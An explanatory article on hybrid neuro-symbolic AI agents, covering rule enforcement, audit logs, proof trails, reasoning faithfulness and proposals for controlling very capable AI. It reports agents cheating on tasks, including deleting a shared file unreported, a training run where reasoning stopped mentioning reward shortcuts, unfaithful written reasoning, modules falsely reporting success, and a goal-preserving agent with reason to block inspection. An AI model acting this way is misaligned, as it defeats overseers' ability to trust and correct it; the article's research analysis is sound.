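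In the customer-service tests, ABCAgent was more consistent than the ordinary agent in telecoms, but its program made little difference to consistency for the airline. In telecoms, ABCAgent's success rate fell from 81.6 per cent for a single attempt to 71.9 per cent for success in all four attempts, while the ordinary agent's fell from 60.8 to 47.4 per cent. For the airline, both agents succeeded in 68.5 per cent of single attempts and had similar results over four.

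ABCAgent could also learn from records of earlier telecoms conversations. When Qi and colleagues gave the ordinary agent the same records, its single-attempt success rate rose from 60.3 to 67.1 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for ABCAgent. The records explain about a third of the gap, and most of the rest seems to come from turning past experience into code.

An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. When Qi and colleagues removed the test on variants, one stored program ignored the details of each record and wrote wrong values into the database. If the online shop's program mishandled refunds for faulty presents, it would do so for every such customer until somebody noticed. The language model writes these programs for itself, and Qi and colleagues recommend that people review them before using them for actions with serious consequences.

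### An ontology that only informs the model

Some systems described as constrained by symbolic knowledge don't enforce anything on the agent's answers. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) studied agents that were given an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts like the one in OntoAgent. The ontology covered job roles, industry terms and measures, regulations, and how work passes between roles. For example, the entry for a product manager lists the figures they watch and the decisions they can approve.

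The experiment had 50 tasks from five industries, including banking and insurance in Vietnam. Three language models did each task three times under four conditions, which gave 1,800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was also the model doing the tasks, the average scores were:

- 0.58 with no added information;
- 0.83 with ordinary paragraphs of reference text;
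- 0.77 with the ontology;
- 0.80 with the ontology and a second model call that judged the quality of each answer.

The ontology helped most on subjects the model probably knew least about. It added 0.28 or more to the scores for the two Vietnamese industries and an average of 0.12 to the scores for the other three. But ordinary text drawn from the same material worked about as well. The ontology sometimes made answers worse. On a question about security levels for payment cards, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.42. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added material crowded out what the model already knew.

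The program converted the ontology into prompt text, which the model was free to contradict. Tuan and Sanyal also took the correct answers from the ontology, so the test largely measured whether the agents used information in their prompts. They propose checking answers against the ontology but haven't built such a check, and the quality judge only flagged weak answers. The study is good evidence that relevant information improves answers, but it doesn't test whether enforcing rules would.

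### Lost usefulness and the work of maintaining rules

The easiest way to make an agent predictable is to forbid almost everything. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the person giving the agent its task tries to misuse it, fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the success rate on these tasks stayed at about 75 per cent.

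*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, had similarly varied results. Its checks reduced success on harmless tasks by 5 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking and 76 for the workplace messaging service Slack. The first two losses could be due to chance, since there were only 20 travel tasks and 16 banking tasks.

A rule can also block actions it should allow. When Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with a correct solution of the task, they found that the check on cancellations was right all 161 times, but the check on baggage was right only twice in 42. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule isn't necessarily correct or complete. It recommends testing every rule, including with scenarios from people who didn't write the rules, and making deliberate changes to see whether the tests detect them.

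Checks of this kind work only when the data is enough to answer the question, so they can't determine whether a grinder that only hums is faulty. Rule writers also can't anticipate every request. A system like LeanGuard refuses anything that no permit covers, such as an exception for a bereaved customer. If a designer sends the refused requests to staff, the outcome depends on the staff member instead of the rule.

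Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. LeanGuard's policies for the shop, the airline and the telecoms company contain 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, because you can't find a mistranslated policy by proving something about the checker. Two of the rules were stricter than the original policies and blocked 164 calls that no other rule would have stopped.

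A change to the tools can make a check useless or harmful. Reddy and colleagues also added checks to a simulated shop whose tools already enforced most of its policy. The checks brought no benefit, and a programming error in them blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Checks chosen for one model may also be too restrictive for another. With GPT-5.2, three airline tasks went worse after the checks blocked something.

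Having a language model write the rules saves labour, but the rules then need to be checked. NOMOS tests the structure of each model-written rule before using it. Without one of these tests, attacks succeeded in 2.1 to 14.3 per cent of cases across three sets of tasks.

### How much depends on the model

An agent's behaviour also varies greatly with the model inside it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating in this test as taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

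Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each cheated. The average was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

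When cheating rates vary this widely between models, the choice of model can matter more than an incomplete set of rules. If a company used Gemini 3.8 Flash with rules that prevented nine tenths of the cheating, the rate would fall from 62.8 to about 6.3 per cent, still almost eight times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent without those rules. But even Astra's rate, if it carried over to real work, would mean 80 cases in 10,000 runs, and nobody could predict which ones. An enforced rule can eliminate one kind of action, while a better model also behaves better in situations that no rule covers.

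Rules can also reduce the differences between models. Without LeanGuard, direct attacks succeeded against the five Qwen models in 40.3 to 74.4 per cent of cases. With it, the range was 3.3 to 11 per cent, although the ban on all changes accounts for much of this. Greater ability was not a substitute for the rules, since among the four models of the same generation, the larger ones were easier to attack.

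A rule against deleting files that other teams are using would have prevented the file's deletion only if the harness had a record of who was using each file. Without that record, the outcome depends on whether the model checks that a file is not in use before deleting it.

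## Can people audit what a hybrid system actually did?

If an agent deletes a shared file that another team was using, the team will want to find out how it happened. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish investigations of this kind from testing a model before release and from monitoring it while it works. Investigators may look for three things:

- A record of events. For example, the agent listed the files in a folder and deleted the largest one a minute later.
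- The reasons the agent gave. It may have written that the file looked like a leftover from an old job.
- The causes of the decision. Perhaps the agent was close to its limit on steps and would have deleted any large file.

An agent can state a reason that had no effect on its decision. To find a cause, investigators can change one circumstance and rerun the agent many times, since a model's output varies. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 60 of 100 runs with the original limit and in 20 of 100 with a more generous one. The limit clearly influenced the decision, although the experiment doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The runs must otherwise use the original model version, prompt and files, so investigators need a good record of events.

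### From a log to an audit

A harness can record an agent's actions whether or not the model mentions them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log that also covers how developers trained, released and monitored the model.

A complete log can still be hard to use. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that a reviewer usually starts with a claim, such as a finding in the agent's final report, and works backwards to the evidence. A plain log lists events in order but doesn't show which of them matter for that claim. Kim and colleagues' program runs alongside Codex and keeps an unchanged copy of each session. A second agent then groups and links the entries. It might note that a command produced a table, that a test checked the table, and that the table supports the conclusion.

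The copied entries deserve more trust than the links because ordinary code extracts the entries, while the links are the second agent's interpretation of them, and that agent may misread a session. A reviewer can check each link by opening the original entry or file behind it. The program takes its entries from the copied session because the signals Codex sends as it works may not cover every tool.

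### Where a proof trail stops

A hybrid system can produce a proof trail, which lists the premises, rule and conclusion of each inference. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a theorem prover designed for this kind of inspection. A language model picks each step from a fixed list of operations, and an engine carries it out in exact arithmetic and issues a certificate that another program can check. When the system failed, researchers could find the first wrong step mechanically, which isn't possible in an ordinary written proof. In all 101 failures they analysed, the first wrong step was the last one in the chain. But the trail doesn't show why the model picked that operation.

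For the coffee grinder, a proof trail might have three lines:

1. The item is faulty (from the language model, citing "only hums").
2. Delivery was 41 days ago, which is within 365 days (from the order record).
3. The customer gets a full refund (from lines 1 and 2 and the clause on faulty items).

An auditor can check line 2 against the order record and line 3 against the policy. Line 1 has a quotation but no derivation, because the model made that inference inside its network.

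The trail also leaves out queries that were never sent to the engine. If the language model chooses the queries, as in OmegaClaw, it might query only the 30-day clause and get a valid proof that this clause doesn't entitle the customer to a refund. If the agent then refuses the refund, an auditor would find no error in the proof. The auditor would have to notice that the clause on faulty items is missing, and the trail wouldn't show why the model never queried it.

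*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate meant to control what a language model can add to the premises. The gate checks each fact or rule the model proposes against the source text and keeps the evidence for it. It also rejects any proposed fact that the rules are supposed to derive. In the shop, the model could not add "the customer gets a refund" as a premise, but it could still add "the item is faulty", because no rule in the policy derives that.

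For some tasks, the gate relies on a language model to compare the premise with its source. Li and colleagues tested this on questions about contracts, using a DeepSeek model to extract the facts twice and keeping only answers on which both attempts agreed. Rechecking the facts against the source removed a quarter of the remaining wrong answers, but the system also answered fewer questions. They acknowledge that the checking model can share the misreading it should catch. Their certificates therefore guarantee that a conclusion follows from the accepted premises, but not that the premises are faithful to the text.

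*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) recommends a similar design for decisions by public agencies, in which language models extract and translate information and a symbolic program does the reasoning. This would let a person who is refused a benefit see which rule the agency applied and dispute a particular fact. A visible wrong premise is much more useful to that person than a fluent letter, even if nobody can explain how the model produced the premise.

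### Parts named after mental abilities

A trail can also mislead if its entries come from parts that don't do what their names suggest. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". According to McDermott, a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" until they show that the program understands anything, and may fool themselves most of all. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, quotes the proposed remedy, which is to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.

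In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, applied this scepticism to an open-source agent with 25 modules around a language model. The modules had names such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace". (A global workspace, in a well-known theory of consciousness, is where the contents of different mental processes compete, and the winner becomes available to all of them.) Four AI agents read the code and answered four questions about each module:

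1. What does it compute?
2. Is this a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple trick under a new name, a placeholder, or only a name?
3. Does the result change what the system does or returns?
4. Does the module affect anything else?

In 18 of the 25 modules, the result never reached any output. The other seven passed only in part, and none of them influenced what the program did next. Four added only decoration, such as a text label in front of a reply. Two did some real computation, but the program discarded the result or falsely reported that an action had succeeded. The last computed seven intermediate results, then called the language model without using any of them.

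Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of the modules. For example, they gave the global workspace 200 different sets of content, and it returned the same "consciousness score" of 0.3867 every time. The experiments revealed five kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A real algorithm has a faulty connection | A planner couldn't solve the example in its own documentation | Good |
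| The algorithm itself is wrong | A "dopamine system" for learning from rewards produced values that grew without limit | Moderate |
| The operation that defines the ability is missing | "Causal reasoning" was right about the direction of cause and effect half the time, no better than guessing | Needs a new program |
| The module interferes with others | "Holographic memory" reset the random-number generator that the whole program used | Should be easy to contain |
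| The module never runs on real input | A "thalamic filter" connected four modules but never called them | Mixed |

Some of these parts could work once repaired. The planner solved one of 36 test tasks at first, 23 after four corrections and all 36 after a fifth. Chen and colleagues also cut another module's error by 52 per cent by using a result that the program had been discarding. They wrote the planning tasks themselves, and the 52 per cent figure comes from a single training run.

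They had written down 61 predictions before the experiments, including some about a second system. Fifty-three held, five failed and three had unclear results. No module that looked inactive in the code turned out to be active. For the 14 modules without an experiment, the verdicts rest on the AI agents' reading of the code, and nobody measured how reliable those agents were. But the agents cited specific lines of code, so other people can check their verdicts.

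The second system's developers were more careful. They had published tests that could prove their claims wrong, including tests for a score meant to measure how strongly the system's parts depend on one another. The code did calculate this score, and it contained a check to distinguish dependence from random noise. But a list omitted two of the four components, including the one that won the selection in the audit, so the running program skipped the check for that component. Noise then scored between 0.42 and 0.46, and the program labelled it as an integrated system.

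The first agent's logs show a confidence of 0.9 from "causal reasoning". This number had no effect on the agent's reply, but an auditor who saw only the logs might think it did. Symbolic code has an advantage here, because people can find such a fault by reading the code. Chen and colleagues estimate that an audit like theirs takes an afternoon.

They followed this with a survey of 59 projects in November, *The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The projects were the most popular ones in the programming language Python that described themselves as cognitive architectures on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A program compared the code files named in each project's documentation with the files that existed:

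- 13 projects (22 per cent) named no files, so there was nothing to check.
- 21 projects (36 per cent) named only files that existed.
- 25 projects (42 per cent) named at least one file that was missing.

Among those 25 projects, the median share of missing files was 8 per cent, and the highest was 79.5 per cent. Of the 186 missing files, 159 had never existed in any published version of the project, so few of the cases can be explained by documentation falling behind after programmers moved or deleted files. One project accounts for 66 of the 159. Without it, the share that never existed falls from 85.5 to 77.5 per cent.

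Chen and colleagues had predicted that at least half of the projects in the survey would have missing files, but fewer than half did. They had also expected more missing files in projects that used more terms from cognitive science, but found no such link. Five older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, had no missing files, though five are too few for a firm comparison. The researchers didn't run any code, so a file that exists may still contain a module as empty as the global workspace. Only one of the 59 projects, the second system from the October audit, included tests that could disprove its own claims.

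### A log designed for institutions

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes Cognitive Core, a system released in April 2026 that records its reasoning as it works. It is for decisions that an organisation may have to explain years later, such as whether a health insurer was right to refuse a treatment. The system divides the work into nine kinds of step: retrieve, classify, investigate, verify, challenge, reflect, deliberate, govern and generate. Each step has its own instructions and must return its result in a fixed form. For instance, a "verify" step lists the rules it checked and any violations it found.

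The "govern" step determines how much human attention a case needs. A decision may go ahead automatically, go ahead with a chance that a person will review it later, wait for a person's approval, or stop. No later step can change this level. In one mode, people write the sequence of steps in advance. In the other, a language model chooses most of the steps, but the program forces some transitions, such as always following a drafted decision with a challenge.

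The log uses a hash, a short code that a standard procedure called SHA-256 calculates from any text. Even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. If cᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by cᵢ)

Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If somebody later changes "not faulty" to "faulty" in the fifth entry, the entry no longer matches its hash, and a program can detect the mismatch. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate that hash and every later one, so an organisation should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

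Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The right answer could be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part, or send it back because the insurer's letter was defective. Two simpler designs, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got the same documents. One decided in a single pass, and the other wrote a plan first. Seck's totals for correct decisions don't match the paper's own case-by-case results:

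| System | Correct, in Seck's totals | Correct, counting the cases | Wrong and not referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Single pass | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Plan first | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Seck considers the last column the most important, because Cognitive Core referred both of its wrong decisions to a person. But it referred seven of the 11 cases in all. If it had picked those seven at random, both errors would have been among them 38 per cent of the time. Seck also doesn't mention any option for the simpler designs to refer cases. The test shows that a referral step can catch errors, but it is too small to show that Cognitive Core picks out errors better than chance. Seck chose the cases to expose particular weaknesses and agrees that 11 cases from one field can't establish general accuracy.

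The log is most informative about a case involving surgery on two levels of the spine, only one of which met the insurer's conditions. Cognitive Core first decided to overturn the refusal in part, which was correct. The "challenge" step then found fault with this decision, the "reflect" step called for a revision, and the second deliberation wrongly overturned the refusal completely. After another failed challenge, the system referred the case to a person. An auditor can see exactly where the system replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Unlike most of the modules in Chen and colleagues' audit, "reflect" clearly influenced the outcome, here for the worse.

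The auditor can't see why the language model found the challenge convincing. The typed steps narrow the question to a few model outputs, each of which contains the model's own account of its reasons. The extra structure also takes time. The four appeals for which Seck gives times took about five to eight minutes each, compared with 12 to 83 seconds for the simpler designs.

### An agent that audited itself

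An agent with a readable memory might try to audit itself. Goertzel describes one such attempt by Max Botnick, the OmegaClaw agent that had objected to his paper on honesty. At a colleague's request, Max examined seven of its beliefs about itself and recorded them as honestly as it could. Another colleague, Kevin, challenged them and found errors that Max had missed.

Max's accounts of this episode conflict. In the first one it gave Goertzel, five of the seven beliefs were inflated and only Kevin's challenge had exposed them. In another, later in the same conversation, Max had caught none of the seven and Kevin had caught two. Perhaps five were inflated and Kevin found only two of them, but then it is unclear how anyone learned of the other three. Goertzel quotes both versions without commenting on the difference and doesn't list the beliefs, so readers can't resolve the conflict.

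Max said it failed because it kept beliefs from different contexts apart and so couldn't notice when they contradicted one another. It therefore proposed that the program compare them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the agent to suspect a problem. The theorem that Goertzel added to his paper also depends on checks that find hidden errors. It limits an agent's total dishonesty only if λθ is greater than B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden errors that audits expose, and B is the burden of honest repair. If audits expose nothing, θ is zero and no penalty is large enough to meet this condition.

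Max estimated θ at 0.286, or two sevenths, which would require a penalty above 3.5 times B. With five sevenths, a penalty above 1.4 times B would be enough, so it matters which count is right. This is one anecdote from the agent's developers, and it can't show how often such self-audits fail. But it illustrates a problem with relying on them, because the only evidence of what the first audit missed is the agent's inconsistent memory.

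### Reading a model's written reasoning

A language model without a symbolic layer can also write long, detailed reasoning for people to read. In Seck's test, the single-pass design correctly wrote that one patient didn't meet the insurer's conditions, then overturned the refusal anyway. The design that planned first did the same after writing a 19,000-character plan.

A model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out what influenced its answer. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer, and checking whether models that follow the hint mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other experiments, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, rephrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer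 stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

Models differ greatly in faithfulness, the degree to which their written reasoning reflects what led to their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The paper also cites an experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

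On logic problems, researchers can check a model's written steps against the output of an exact solver. *Not What You Meant* (2026) did this for puzzles whose prompts specified a precise meaning for the word "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned soundly in every answer whose steps could be checked. The older o4-mini reasoned soundly in 74 of 96 checkable answers under one of the meanings, and some models gave right answers with wrong derivations. Newer models seem much better at writing valid reasoning, but even a valid derivation may not be how the model reached its answer.

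Training can also accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts to a high score also applied to the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run.

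In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. The run wasn't part of any released model.

Somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better, but could still have found the shortcuts by examining its solutions. A harness that records actions and results has the same advantage, because the record doesn't depend on what the model mentions. Such records become more important if written reasoning gets less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models.

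A hybrid system still has the problem if a language model supplies its premises. The model's explanation of why it entered "not faulty" is also written reasoning, and it can leave out a cause in the same way.

### Readable checkpoints inside the model

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) makes a more radical proposal, which is to build a model whose internal computation passes through several readable checkpoints. People could understand these checkpoints without extra tools, and changing one would change the computation that follows. Existing tools try to reconstruct what a network is doing from its internal values, but Yang argues that they introduce errors of their own and often fail when people use them to correct a model's behaviour.

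Yang's own example is a customer's refund request, with a check on the amount before the system commits to it. For the coffee grinder, the checkpoints might be "fault: yes", "days since delivery: 41" and "amount: $180". If an employee changed the first to "fault: no", the later steps would have to use the new value. The entry would therefore be a cause of the decision, whereas a sentence in written reasoning may have no effect on it. Yang wants several checkpoints because a single one shows only one moment in the computation, which isn't enough to trace an error to the step that caused it.

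A symbolic core that queries the model about whether the grinder is faulty already creates one such checkpoint between two calls to the model. Yang would place checkpoints within a single call, even within the computation of one token. This would give auditors a more detailed record, but the network would still fill in each value by a process that nobody can read. The checkpoints would also have to carry all the relevant information. If the network could pass details of the customer's letter around the "fault" entry, those details might influence the amount without appearing in the record. Preventing this would lose any information the checkpoints couldn't represent.

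Yang's paper is a proposal without experiments, and it names three unsolved problems. Nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, and decades of work on Cyc didn't produce one. Existing hybrids of this kind mostly use small networks and a fixed procedure for one task. It is also unclear which knowledge belongs in the symbolic part. Exact rules suit some concepts, such as a valid date, but others have no sharp definition, and people apply them by comparing new cases with familiar ones. "Faulty" is probably one of these, so even a model with readable checkpoints might record "fault: yes" without a rule to justify it.

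## Would a hybrid design keep a much more capable AI under control?

When an online shop finds that its agent has wrongly refused refunds, staff can read the log, correct a rule and pay the customers. This works because the staff understand refunds at least as well as the agent does and can undo the mistake. Both conditions may fail with an AI that is much better than people at planning and research. People would need controllability (the ability to direct, limit, correct and stop a system) before anything went wrong.

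Several researchers hope to control a much more capable AI through its architecture instead of relying only on training one model to behave well. Their proposals rely on goals written in English, built-in objectives, mathematical proofs or a division of labour. Nobody has tried any of these on AI far beyond human ability, so the evidence consists of arguments and experiments with weaker systems.

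### Goals written in English

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, made the case for what they called language agents. These are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example was a simulated village, in which each agent noted what it saw, used the model to pick out important memories and wrote a plan for the next day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based their case on three claims:

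- People can state a goal in words. Researchers once tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick over instead. A language agent could follow the instruction "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model's common sense would rule out the trick.
- A language agent can distinguish ends from means. An agent trained to open chests with keys also collected keys it didn't need. A language model can work out that spare keys are useless.
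- The stored sentences determine what the agent does. People can therefore read them, predict its actions and stop a dangerous plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then revised an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He had put the chance that AGI would lead to a catastrophic loss of human control at about 10 per cent, by multiplying the probabilities of four steps (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). When they greatly reduced the first three probabilities for language agents, the result was 0.05 per cent. With smaller reductions, it was 1.9 per cent. The estimated risk is therefore between about 5 and 200 times lower for language agents, but both figures are based on the two philosophers' judgement, not on measurement.

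The first claim has partly held up, since current models usually understand what people ask for. But a model can understand an instruction and not follow it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Developers also train models with rewards for completing tasks, so a badly chosen reward can shape a model's behaviour before anyone writes a goal for the agent.

The third claim is weaker still, because a sentence in a file controls an agent only if the network acts on it, and a model's written reasons can leave out what influenced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a future model, "GPT-10", that develops goals of its own. They thought it would have trouble pursuing them inside a language agent, because it wouldn't know that its answers were driving an agent, its weights wouldn't change while the agent ran, and any long-term plan would have to go into a memory that people can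 read.

The first of these reasons no longer applies, because today's harnesses give the model a list of its tools and developers train models to use them. The last reason applies only if the memory stays readable. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the harness preserved its private reasoning than when it relied on readable notes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested keeping the model at the level of GPT-4, which they thought reasoned well enough, and improving the memory and tools around it. Developers have instead made the models much stronger. Another suggestion was to have a model like GPT-4 rate how dangerous a stronger model's plans are. This would work only if the weaker model could understand the plans, and specialists already struggle to read some of the proofs that AI systems write.

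A goal can also fail to cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent running a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with people, that discovers intelligent creatures harmed by the mining. They expect that the agent could describe the creatures and that its reasoning would probably remain readable. They concede a real danger that it would keep mining, but add that people might do the same and that designers could add automatic monitoring.

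Seth Herd, who has spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, makes a related case in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. In the agents he describes, a language model selects the next mental step, as rule matching does in ACT-R. His main argument is that companies will probably build such agents anyway, so a safety method that fits them is more likely to be used than one that requires a different kind of training. Designers could list openness to correction among the agent's goals and program the agent to ask for human inspection when a plan might violate those goals.

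Herd is more cautious than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about what English sentences reveal. He notes that nobody knows how much computation lies behind each sentence, that transcripts will soon be too long for people to read, and that an agent's interpretation of its goals may drift as it learns. He also points out a conflict in his own suggestions. An agent with the goal of keeping its goals unchanged has a reason to stop people from inspecting its thoughts, because they might then change those goals. Even though that goal and the instruction to allow inspection are both in plain English, the model has to decide which one takes priority.

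### A planner with built-in objectives

LeCun wants safety to come from objectives that are part of the machinery. His design doesn't have a language model at its centre, and most of its parts would be neural networks, but it depends on the same idea that a suitable architecture makes AI controllable. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) describes how it would choose an action:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
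2. The planner imagines a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state that would result.
4. A task objective measures how far this state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives measure how unsafe it is. The guardrails are "immutable".
5. The planner searches for the sequence that scores best on all the objectives.

LeCun has kept to this plan. LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and LeCun (2026) presents the design as a long-term vision. He considers world models crucial for safe action, according to Brown University's (2026) report on his April 2026 lecture.

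Control depends heavily on how the planner combines its objectives. Suppose it adds each plan's task and danger scores and chooses the plan with the lowest total. A careful plan scores 6 on the task and 0 on danger, for a total of 6. A reckless plan scores 1 on the task and 4 on danger, for a total of 5, so the planner chooses it. A strict limit on danger would prevent this, but someone would have to set the limit and decide what the system should do when no plan meets it.

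The guardrails also check the outcome that the world model predicts, not the real one. Suppose the world model mistakes one dangerous plan in 1,000 for a safe one. A planner that searches through ten dangerous plans will rarely find one that looks safe. A planner that searches through 100,000 will find about 100, and it will choose one of them if that plan is predicted to do the task best. A more powerful search therefore needs a more accurate world model, and making the guardrails impossible to change doesn't help.

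Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem, meaning that nobody knows how to give it the motives its designers want. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to him by suggesting changes to the design that might address the problem. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody expects it to work, because AI systems may soon write their own safety proposals and researchers need practice finding faults in such proposals.

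### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that a system is safe before anyone uses it. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

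They argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee, since testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing also relies on conditions staying similar. A driverless car's record of a million safe miles may no longer apply once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

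A proof of this kind would cover only situations that fit the world model's assumptions. Suppose a warehouse robot detects people 10 metres away, moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs 2 seconds to stop. The world model assumes that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second. While the robot stops, a person can cover 4 metres and the robot at most 2, so at least 4 metres remain between them. The proof is correct under that assumption, but someone on an electric scooter at 6 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time and may hit the robot before it stops.

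To address this problem, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model should include every effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For example, engineers could assume that anyone in the warehouse might move at 6 metres per second, and then give the robot better brakes or make it slower. They could also use several world models, or assign probabilities to them. Each of these measures makes the guarantee more robust, but a very cautious model may leave the robot with little it is allowed to do.

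Doubt about the world model also limits how much any proof can say. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of serious harm is at most 0.1 per cent if the model is right, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model omits something important. In the worst case, the total chance of harm is:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 ≈ 0.051

This is about 5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model, so a verifier a hundred times stricter would hardly change the result.

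An AI that trades, does research and talks to millions of people has an environment that is much harder to model than a warehouse, which has walls and only a few kinds of things that move. The AI's environment has no such boundary, and people react to what the AI does. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations. They use this as an argument against relying on tests, but it is also a problem for anyone writing the world model. D'Avila Garcez acknowledges a similar limit. He hopes that his cycle of training and rule extraction will approximate the real world better over time, but says there are "no guarantees".

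Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI must never do anything that may plausibly harm a person. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they concede are not easy to write. Even Amazon's far simpler rule about logging had four different meanings after translation.

Verification is more reliable for software. D'Avila Garcez attributes the safety concerns about agents to the unintended consequences of running code that has no formally defined meaning. If the code's meaning were formally defined, a verifier could prove that a program sends messages only to approved addresses, but not how the recipients will react. Checks such as LeanGuard already provide limited guarantees of this kind about an agent's actions. Proofs could therefore make the barrier around a capable AI much harder to break, but they would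 not settle whether everything the AI is allowed to do inside the barrier is harmless.

### Many bounded parts

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, questions whether a very capable AI has to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he writes that studies of superintelligence had usually assumed a single rational mind pursuing its goals, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. He instead describes general intelligence as a range of AI services that people develop and use for particular tasks.

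In a later essay, Drexler calls this arrangement an open agency and compares it to how people organise large projects. To build a factory, for example, several models would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan with the models' advice. Separate systems would then carry out small parts of it with fixed budgets and deadlines, while others monitored the results. The goal would be an instruction to the planners, the plan would be a document, and no component would both make the plan and carry it out. Any component could still be extremely capable, because the design divides the work without limiting ability.

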